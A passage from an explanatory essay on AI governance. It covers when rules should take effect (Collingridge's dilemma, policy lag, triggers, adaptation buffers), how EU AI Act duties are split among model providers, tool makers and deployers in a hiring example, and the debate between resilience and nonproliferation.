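Some changes in the invented state would also become hard to reverse sooner than others. Parliament could change tax rates in its next budget, but recruiting and training an army of people who could refuse an order would take years, and the decision to do so would rest with a government that no longer needed their agreement.

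## When rules should take effect

The hypothetical tax office could have kept 500 assessors at little cost in its first year of using AI, but nobody had a reason to require it. By year 10 the reason would have been obvious, but the office would have needed two years of training before it could comply.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that society can still control a technology early in its life but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow," he wrote (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

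### Two ways out of the dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, notes that Collingridge never wrote his dilemma as a formal argument, and supplies one. Either a technology is young and nobody knows what to change, or it is mature and change is hard. In this form, the argument has two weak points, since regulators may sometimes know enough early, and societies may sometimes keep a mature technology easy to change.

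*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds many cases of the first kind. A new engine may work unlike any earlier one but emit familiar chemicals. Rules on car pollution still arrived after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and then largely caught up. The article counts late rules as a success only if the environment can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

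It finds that regulation is harder where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology's capabilities are broad and loosely defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. Some of its dangers are more familiar, though. For example, engineers at a power company know how intruders get into control systems, whether or not an AI system wrote the attack code.

Collingridge himself concentrated on keeping the cost of late changes low. He preferred small, reversible decisions and considered how much it would cost to correct a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he expected that cost to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A data centre has all four features, while the insurer's $12-a-month model rental has none, though the rental would become harder to give up if staff forgot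 how to answer luggage claims themselves.

Gradual adoption can ease the dilemma, because knowledge of a product may grow faster than dependence on it. Suppose the invented product with the 80% ceiling spreads in a country of 50 million adults. In year 3 about 1.9 million people use it. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has then affected about 190 people, enough for an attentive regulator to notice, while 96% of adults still manage without the product. By year 6, 40% use it, so the regulator has only a short time to act. Gradual adoption doesn't help with harms that appear only when use is widespread, such as a whole profession losing its skills.

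A sudden rollout removes the early period but does not create dependence overnight. When Google showed AI Overviews to every American searcher in May 2024, it could still have easily withdrawn them a week later. A regulator that already had the power to order a pause could have acted within that week, but a parliament would not have had time to pass a law. If harm occurs before release, as at Hugging Face, nobody depends on the system yet, and the difficulty is learning about the danger.

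### The pacing problem

Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to write. The pacing problem is that parliaments are slow. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." This slightly overstates the law's lag, since existing law already covers fraud committed with a chatbot. The lag matters most when a harm needs a new rule.

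A short formula shows how much the delay matters. Let L be the policy lag, the months between noticing a problem and a rule about it taking effect, and let d be the months in which use doubles. Then

growth in use during the lag = 2^(L/d)

If use doubles every 6 months and the rule takes 24, use doubles four times and ends up 16 times as large.

ChatGPT has the longest public series of weekly user figures. Brady (2023), in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*, reports that Altman announced 100 million on 6 November 2023. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, reports that Altman announced more than 800 million on 6 October 2025. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026.

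The doubling time, d, is the number of months between two readings divided by log₂ of the factor by which use grew. From 2023 to 2025, use grew eightfold in 23 months, or three doublings, so d was about 7.7 months. Over the following year, use grew by half, so d was about 20 months.

| Policy lag | Growth in users at the 2023–2025 pace | Growth in users at the 2025–2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
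| 12 months | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 24 months | 8.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 36 months | 26-fold | 3.4-fold |

A rule takes effect before use doubles only if the lag, L, is shorter than the doubling time, d. Faster lawmaking helps most when use is growing fastest. Cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth in use during the lag from about ninefold to threefold at the earlier pace, but only from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold at the later one.

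The later growth rate depends on which user count is taken as the endpoint. The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report that lists OpenAI's published figures, gives just over a billion at the end of August. Measured to then, use grew only 1.6-fold in 24 months. OpenAI reported another 200 million users within about a month, but some of that jump may be rounding, because the company often gives figures as "more than" a round number. In early December it was still reporting "over 1.2 billion".

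Doubling also cannot go on for ever. Ninefold growth from 800 million weekly users would give about 7 billion, most of the people alive. In the invented S-curve, use doubles about every eight months in the early years. If lawmakers in year 3 assumed that this would continue, they would expect use to grow 20-fold in three years, from 3.8% of adults to 76%, but use reaches only 40%. The formula works best early in a curve, when lawmakers also know least.

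### What a count of users leaves out

The number of weekly users is a crude measure of exposure to AI because it leaves out how much people use it. Altman's 2023 and 2025 figures also covered OpenAI's API, where traffic rose thirtyfold, from 200 million tokens a minute to 6 billion, while ChatGPT's users grew eightfold. At that pace, API traffic would grow 35-fold during a 24-month lag before a rule took effect. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* later reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users. Since October 2025, API traffic had grown at least 2.5-fold and the number of users by about an eighth.

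Tokens are not a measure of harm either, and both measures miss the people others use AI on. A model may reject the CV of a job applicant who has never opened ChatGPT. Many of the EU's rules are about people in that position.

### The EU's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law's duties start on different dates. Its high-risk duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring, and AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for both groups. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the amended dates.

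| Date | Step | Months since the proposal | ChatGPT's weekly users at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | None |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 200 million |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 | 700 million |
| 2 August 2026 | Act applies generally, without the high-risk duties | 63 | Just over 1 billion |
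| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 79 | – |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 87 | – |

The first group of high-risk duties was originally due on 2 August 2026 and the second a year later. The postponement delays the first by 16 months and the second by 12. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. The Commission had argued that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, and that several governments had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a firm could have spent a lot of money and still not known whether it complied. But the delay rewarded firms that had waited, and digital-rights groups opposed it.

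Five or six years from proposal to application is not unusual for a large European law. The EU's data protection regulation took 76 months, from January 2012 to May 2018. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared. Those duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, by which time it had about 700 million weekly users.

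The high-risk duties mostly concern what organisations do with AI, so the relevant measure is use by enterprises, not ChatGPT's growth. Official figures for 2021 to 2025 imply that the share of EU enterprises using AI doubles about every 35 months. If that pace continued, the share would grow 4.8-fold between the proposal and December 2027, to about 37%. The 16-month postponement accounts for a factor of about 1.4 of that growth. Much of this use is in marketing and office work, so the figures measure how fast AI is spreading, not how many people high-risk systems will harm while the duties are on hold.

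### Dates, triggers and reviews

A fixed date lets firms plan and leaves no doubt about when a duty begins. It also requires lawmakers to guess, years ahead, when the rule will be needed and when firms will be able to comply. If they guess badly, they can change the date, as the EU did, but that takes another law.

A trigger is a measured condition, agreed in advance, that brings a rule or safeguard into force. Because the political argument happens beforehand, an agency can act as soon as the condition is met. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission.

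Liu suggests reviewing warehouses that install robots if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. A review would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. Liu offers these numbers as illustrations and has not tested them.

Liu's first trigger would catch a sudden change but could miss a slow one. If robot hours rise by 19% every year and workers' hours fall by 9%, then after three years the robots are working 69% more and the workers 25% less, but no single year has met the condition. To catch gradual change, a trigger also needs a cumulative limit, such as a 20% fall in workers' hours since the robots arrived.

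Triggers also depend on accurate measurement. If an American law had been set to take effect once 15% of firms used AI, it would have done so in November 2025 only because the Census Bureau reworded its question. Firms might also manipulate a figure that triggers new duties for them. Liu therefore wants outsiders to check the data and governments to revise the thresholds.

Thresholds can go out of date too. Suppose a worrying skill first appears in a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year. Two years later, a developer can train a model with the same skill using about a ninth of the computing, well below the AI Act's threshold. The Act allows the Commission to update the threshold and to designate models below it, but it has to notice those models first.

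AI developers have their own version, the if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will not go further until it has certain safeguards. Such a commitment doesn't depend on a forecast of when the capability will arrive, so it suits people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. OpenAI, for example, limited who could use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities because it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

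However, the commitment depends on the developer's tests and willingness to keep its word. Under its framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The tests can also cause harm, as happened at Hugging Face.

The third method is periodic review, in which an agency looks at the evidence at set intervals. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission is to consider once a year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. If a problem is equally likely to begin on any day, it waits six months on average for a yearly review. At ChatGPT's earlier pace, use would grow 1.7-fold in that time. Reviews work better for detecting slow change, provided that reviewers compare the current year with the first year as well as the previous one.

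| Method | During gradual adoption | After a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Works if lawmakers roughly guess the pace | Likely to be too late |
| Trigger | Works if it counts cumulative change | Works if measurement is frequent and the response is ready |
| Periodic review | Can notice slow change | Waits for the next review |

A law can combine these methods. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the postponed high-risk duties should begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final regulation kept those dates but no longer tied the start to the Commission's confirmation, so firms have more certainty, but the duties will not begin earlier if the standards are ready early.

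Liu distinguishes the delay before governments can see a change, the delay before they respond, and the delay before help reaches the people affected. A trigger mainly shortens the second. He counts a response only when it creates an enforceable duty, starts a formal review, or brings funding or other practical help, so an official's speech doesn't end the second delay. The policy-lag formula begins when somebody notices the problem, so it leaves out the first delay. If noticing takes 6 months and legislating takes 24, AI use has 30 months to grow.

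### Adaptation buffers

Sometimes the government's main task is to prepare everybody else. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, proposes a way to time that work. She considers AI that could help a terrorist attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The first model with such a skill will be expensive, and few people will have access to it. Other developers will then match it more cheaply, until anyone can download a model that does the same. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, when society knows what is coming and can strengthen its defences.

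Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced systems by watching the largest computing clusters, which are few and expensive. Keeping one particular skill out of people's hands is harder, because the skill takes less computing power each year and the government has to watch more and more computers. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. She considers permanent restriction both unworkable and dangerous to freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

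Her examples of how to use the buffer include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these examples only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that societies should adapt to AI as well as restrict what it can do, and called their capacity to adapt "resilience".

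The buffer may be short. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. In late 2024, it estimated that the best openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months.

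These are averages over general tests, and a model that matches another on an exam may be worse at hacking a power station. They are also measured from a model's release. If a developer first keeps a model to itself or to selected organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in 2026, defenders have more time, provided they learn what it can do.

A simple condition shows what a short gap means for policy. Let T be the time a defence takes to build, G the gap between the first capable model and an open equivalent, and W the warning that forecasters give before the first model arrives. The defence is ready in time if

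W + G ≥ T

Suppose a power company needs 18 months to replace its control software. If open models trail frontier models by 12 months, the company needs 6 months' warning. If they trail by 3 months, it needs 15. With a gap as short as Epoch AI's latest estimate, nearly all of the company's preparation time has to come from forecasting. Forecasts work best when capability rises smoothly, and a sudden jump could leave the company with no warning.

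Toner recommends lengthening both parts by delaying the open release of new capabilities and getting better at predicting specific dangers. She accepts that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly improves models already released. Her approach is meant to address people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. It also does not fit the slow harms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because those harms have no date on which a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone.

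### Why events produce laws and trends rarely do

Lawmakers often have a bill ready long before an event creates enough pressure to pass it. A bill to strengthen US drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the bill became law the following June. An event like that gives the public a date, named victims and a company to blame, and opponents of the bill have to explain why they would let it happen again.

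The 2026 incidents also brought official action, and the quickest kinds did not need a new statute. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI under existing laws. But a visible event does not speed up every law, or stop one that is already finished. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties is dated 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, and it appeared in the EU's official journal eight days after the company disclosed the attack. Those duties mainly concern other uses of AI, so the postponement was not a direct response to the intrusion, but its timing shows that one event may have little effect on a process that has been under way for months.

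Laws that follow an event also tend to fit that event too closely, as OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach did.

Slow harm gives lawmakers much less to react to. According to the UCLA Law Review article, the benefits of an innovation usually come at once to people who can see them, while the harms are delayed and spread across everybody. Genus and Stirling cite lead as an example of how expert opinion can add to the delay. In the 1930s, the main authority on lead set a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. American drivers could buy leaded petrol for more than 70 years, and the harm from any single day's exhaust would have been too small to make the news.

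Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, argues that firms may first respond to AI by not hiring, which is slow to appear in statistics because nobody loses a job. Suppose a firm of 200 people stops recruiting and 10% of its staff leave each year. After five years it has 118 people, but it has dismissed no one, so there has been no notice of mass layoffs and no obvious news story. Liu adds that employment figures record whether people have jobs but generally not whether robots have taken over half of their work.

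Slow change sometimes needs no response. In Chen's model, slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb the disruption, and new tasks may appear as fast as old ones disappear. But without data collected from the start, successful adjustment looks much the same as unnoticed damage.

A slow trend has no clear date on which a rule should take effect, but a trigger can set one. If a rule had required the tax office to start recruiting once fewer than 600 of its 1,000 assessors were left, the rule would have applied a little over three years after the change to AI. The office would then have had about 13 months before it dropped below the 500 assessors it needed, and it would still have had enough experienced assessors to train the new ones.

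## What rules should cover and whom they should bind

A well-timed rule does little good if it covers the wrong thing or binds somebody who can't fix the problem. For example, a rule that makes the tax office recruit once it has fewer than 600 assessors places no obligation on the company that supplies the AI system, although that company may know how the system performs in every other tax office that uses it.

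The two basic kinds of product rules are checks before sale and duties that last as long as people use the product. American drug law has both. Since 1938, manufacturers have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and they now also have to report side effects that appear afterwards.

### Gates and continuing duties

Rules that apply before release suit dangers that arrive with a new model. If a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws, it can do so on the day of its release, so a duty to monitor its use would begin too late. These rules may require a test for one dangerous ability, set a threshold above which the developer must add safeguards, or require a licence that a government can refuse.

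OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote for itself, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI runs the tests and judges the safeguards itself, although it also earns money from the release.

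Continuing duties suit dangers that grow with use. The EU AI Act sets such duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used correctly, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial law.

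Monitoring works much better when reports reach somebody who can compare them. Suppose a hiring tool misreads foreign diplomas and wrongly rejects one applicant in 500. An employer with 200 applicants a year would see this error about once every two and a half years, and would probably take it for bad luck. If 1,000 such employers reported every case, the provider would receive about 400 reports a year.

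Continuing duties usually produce reports only after somebody has been harmed. They also bind only organisations that a regulator can find and fine. A person who downloads a model to attack a power station will not comply with them.

### One hiring tool, three companies

The AI Act combines the two designs for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the provider does this check itself. The continuing duties then begin, and some fall on the customer.

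Suppose a large AI company rents out a general-purpose model. A small software firm uses it to build a low-code recruitment tool, in which personnel staff choose criteria from menus. A supermarket chain subscribes to the tool and uses it to rank applicants for store jobs. The duties for hiring systems begin on 2 December 2027.

The tool is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission gives a similar example of a system that matches candidates to vacancies, which cannot use the Act's exemptions because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Having a manager approve each ranking would not exempt the supermarket's tool. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

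| Company | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; agree in writing what information and technical help the tool maker will get |
| Tool maker | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy and design for human oversight; complete the conformity assessment; register the tool in an EU database; monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
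| Supermarket | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign trained staff to oversee the tool; monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months; tell workers and applicants about it; suspend it and report if it becomes dangerous |

The amended Act still lets member states give workers stronger protection, as a copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, points out that the duties may also apply directly to an American company that uses AI to assess candidates in the EU.

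Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lawmakers should label whole fields such as hiring "high-risk". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that tasks may differ more within a field than between fields. For example, software that turns a scanned CV into text is far less consequential than software that rejects the applicant. The Act partly allows for this by letting providers claim an exemption for systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but a regulator can overrule it.

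Most of the work falls on the tool maker, which may have only 20 employees and may not know what data the model was trained on. The Act therefore requires a written agreement between the tool maker and its suppliers on the information and help the tool maker needs. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The amended article lists AI models among the supplies the agreement must cover.

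The tool maker might also train the model further on old job applications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses when this creates a new model with a new provider. The threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ calculations, that is about 3 × 10²⁴, far more than anybody would use to train on job applications. The tool maker would therefore remain responsible for its tool, and the model company for the model.

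### When the customer becomes the provider

The division of duties can change after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the current law, lists three ways a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on the system, making a "substantial modification" to it, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a case much like the supermarket's. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds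 a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes probably make the retailer the provider, and the system needs a new conformity assessment. General EU guidance on product rules allows a company to skip new tests on anything the modification does not affect.

The tool maker then stops being the provider of that system but must still help. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

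Smaller changes are harder to classify. The supermarket might use the tool's built-in menu to lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. It might extend the tool from store jobs to every job it advertises, or retrain it each year on recent applications. The tool maker might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Schnurr thinks the answer depends heavily on which changes the tool maker anticipated in its original assessment. Assessing a wide range of settings at the start is more work for the tool maker, but it lowers the risk that customers will become providers when they later change the tool.

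Low-code tools make it easy to become a provider by accident. Suppose the supermarket never buys a recruitment product, but one of its personnel officers uses the automation tool in the office subscription, as Ines did with her invoices, and spends an afternoon building a workflow that reads CVs and ranks applicants. As Schnurr reads the Act, a company that builds a ranking tool on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes nothing in the general-purpose system itself. On this reading, the supermarket is now responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

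The office software company may not have to help the supermarket, because a supplier has no duty to cooperate with the new provider if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, though Schnurr says it is still unclear what form the statement should take. The supermarket would then have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to carry them out.

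### What nobody in the chain can see

The officer who built the workflow at least made a decision that an inspector could later identify. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department ranks candidates by hand, but some of its staff use the assistant to summarise CVs, and later to compare candidates' skills and degrees. No manager decided to use AI for hiring, and a general-purpose assistant has no original assessment to compare the new use with. It is unclear whether or when the company becomes a provider.

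The Act also has trouble with small updates that add up. Suppose that a tool shortlists older and younger applicants at equal rates, and that each quarterly retraining lowers the rate for older applicants by 2%. Each update is a small change from the previous version, but after 12 updates, older applicants' shortlisting rate is 0.98¹² ≈ 78% of younger applicants'. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination, and the tool would fall below that mark only in its third year. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, much like a trigger based on cumulative change, though he notes that this would add to the cost of compliance.

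Sometimes a system fails although nobody has changed it. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one supplier's software to score patients' risk before surgery, and another supplier's software uses that score to decide how sensitive its ward alarms should be. A routine update makes the scoring software more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may warn nurses too late, even though neither supplier has made a substantial modification.

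Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each company can see the "accountability horizon". The supermarket may not know which model ranks its applicants. The model company sees requests from the tool maker's account but doesn't know they concern supermarket jobs. The Act does little to change this, since a customer that modifies a system appears to have no duty to tell the original provider.

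When a tool maker rents a model through a cloud platform, it has a contract with the platform and perhaps none with the company that made the model. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls such platforms influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that information should follow the existing contracts, from the model company to the platform and then to the tool maker.

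That is more practical than expecting a firm of 20 people to negotiate with suppliers it has never heard of. But Schnurr would also limit the Act's duty to suppliers whose contract with the provider concerns the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out use in high-risk systems in their terms. He worries that otherwise the rules for these systems would spread to ordinary digital services. His papers belong to a CERRE series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty. According to the papers, these companies are not responsible for the contents.

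Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh studied this imbalance in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021). They point out that companies renting out AI have significant power because so many applications run on their services. They also examine how far EU law makes a supplier responsible for the personal data its customers send through the service, such as the applicants' CVs in the supermarket's case, and whether the supplier can claim protection from liability when a customer uses the service illegally.

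A service can be harmless in one application and harmful in another. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines how ready-made AI services can lead to bias in the applications that customers build. For example, a model that scores fluent prose highly might be useful for editing letters but unfair for ranking applicants for shelf-stacking jobs. The model company can test for fluency but not for every job the model might be used to fill.

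Suppliers could look for signs of such uses in their traffic. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) discusses usage patterns that could justify a closer look. Hundreds of CVs in a row, each followed by a request for a score, would be an obvious one. The paper also raises legal and technical difficulties with monitoring. In this case, the supplier would have to inspect applicants' personal details to protect the applicants, and a few large companies would learn even more about everybody else's business.

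These gaps also weaken liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. A rejected applicant who sues has to show what went wrong and who was at fault. The cause could be the model, the tool maker's instructions to the model, or the score the supermarket chose, and the applicant may have no access to any of them.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep control as close as possible to the people who use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on chips, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and keep working.

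Marchant and Stevens distinguished four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse risks in advance, take precautions in advance, hold people liable for harm afterwards, or build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor, who adopt this classification, think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. Liability suits it better, but causes are hard to prove, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

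Their first argument against nonproliferation is that it is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a rich state can easily afford even the best ones. Like Toner, they expect restrictions to become more intrusive as computing costs fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that restriction would do harm even if it worked. With fewer models, more applications would depend on each one, and an attacker who found a weakness in a model could exploit it in every application that used the model. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for the same reason. Governments that relied on restriction might also neglect other defences, and would be badly exposed if someone stole a model. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access that serious safety research requires.

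They sort their own measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets, which would also help against shocks that have nothing to do with AI
- building the ability to respond, through research on risks, openness from developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI
- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and encouragement for defenders to use AI themselves
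- spreading AI and control over it, through competition, open models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposed policies "no regret" because they expect them to help whatever AI becomes. The exceptions are policies that spread AI by promoting open models and competition, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies cautiously, while being ready to change course.

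The law professor Paul Ohm is sympathetic but thinks they rely too much on resilience. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, he agrees that laws against the distant dangers of AGI would be premature. But he objects that milder measures, such as research funding and early warning, leave alone the people who profit from AI and already have too much power. The hiring case partly supports his complaint. Better reporting would help the supermarket's applicants, but the model company could still set the terms for everyone below it.

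### The case for restricting early

The best argument for restricting a dangerous ability early is that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology because both could cause rare, catastrophic and irreversible failures. Models are so easy to copy that restricting them after release is very difficult, which makes the period before release more important.

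A temporary restriction can still be useful. If developers delayed the open release of a dangerous ability by nine months, the power company replacing its control software would have nine more months to finish. The argument for such a delay holds even if nobody knows the probability of an attack, as long as the danger is plausible, the defence is slow and the restriction lasts for a while.

Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher standard. They regard estimates of catastrophic risk from AI as personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to refuse a permanent ban based on speculation, but a weaker objection to a delay of a few months for an ability that testers have already observed.

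Hacking is the most useful test of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that better tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders, so restricting them would backfire unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their strongest hacking abilities to selected organisations or testers. This shows that the developers took the possibility of such a change seriously, though it doesn't prove that one has happened. A temporary limit that gives defenders access first would also serve one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own aims, getting AI into defenders' hands.

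Makrehchi proposes a similar division. He would govern ordinary uses, such as customer service, with standards, audits and liability, and reserve capability thresholds, staged release and off-switches for extreme ones. But the same model may serve both kinds of use.

### Four combinations of rules and reality

Governments have to choose rules before they know how AI will develop. Change could be gradual or sudden, and lawmakers could prepare for either, so there are four possible outcomes.

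| Change turns out to be | Rules rely on | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Continuing duties | Reports and reviews reveal the hiring tool's drift after some applicants have lost out | Steady compliance work, and harm to the earliest victims |
| Gradual | Gates | The tool passes its assessment and then drifts unnoticed; small firms struggle to pass the gate at all | Slow harm, fewer suppliers and delayed benefits |
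| Sudden | Continuing duties | The first report of a dangerous ability arrives after somebody has used it | Damage that may be irreversible |
| Sudden | Gates | Safeguards come before release, if the tests find the ability and the gate binds every capable developer | Delay, and whatever the tests miss |

A missing gate can do more harm than an unnecessary one because it could allow a catastrophe. An unnecessary gate wastes money and time, but a government can remove it, though small suppliers that left the market may not return. The comparison also depends on whether the gate works, which supporters of early restriction often leave out.

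Let s be the chance of a sudden danger, g the cost of a gate that proves unnecessary, m the harm from the danger if there is no gate, and e the share of that harm that the gate would prevent. The gate is worthwhile if

s > g / (g + e × m)

Suppose the harm m is 50 times the cost g. A perfect gate would be worth building if the chance of a sudden danger were above 2%. If the gate prevented only a tenth of the harm, because other developers soon released similar models, the chance would have to be above 17%. If it prevented only a hundredth, the chance would have to be above 67%.

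Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to put a number on s. They oppose nonproliferation mostly because they think e is small, or even negative if restriction draws effort away from better defences. Their claim about e is easier to investigate than the chance of catastrophe, because researchers can measure how soon other developers match a restricted ability, whether outsiders get round the limits, and whether defenders use the time they gain.

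One measure that helps in all four cases is incident reports that travel up the supply chain. When change is gradual, they let a provider add up rare faults, and when it is sudden, they warn other users quickly. They also show what a gate has missed. To be useful, they have to pass the accountability horizon, so the supermarket's report must reach the model company as well as the tool maker.

A record of which applications run on which model would also help. If an update made a model misread foreign diplomas, or if the model company had to withdraw the model, the company could alert the tool makers, who could alert employers. The EU database lists high-risk systems, but it can't include a workflow that a personnel officer built in an afternoon and never reported. A complete record would reveal commercial secrets, so a regulator or another trusted body might have to hold it.

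Employers also need a way to work without the system. The AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a dangerous system, but the supermarket can realistically do that only if it can still choose staff by hand. Practising this for a week each year would cost little. It would prepare the supermarket for an outage, a bad update or a regulator's order, and keep its staff able to judge the tool's rankings.

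Governments also need people who can test AI systems themselves. These experts could run a gate, read incident reports, and notice when a developer describes its model inaccurately. Whistleblower protection would help with dangers that arise before release, when only the developer's employees know about them.

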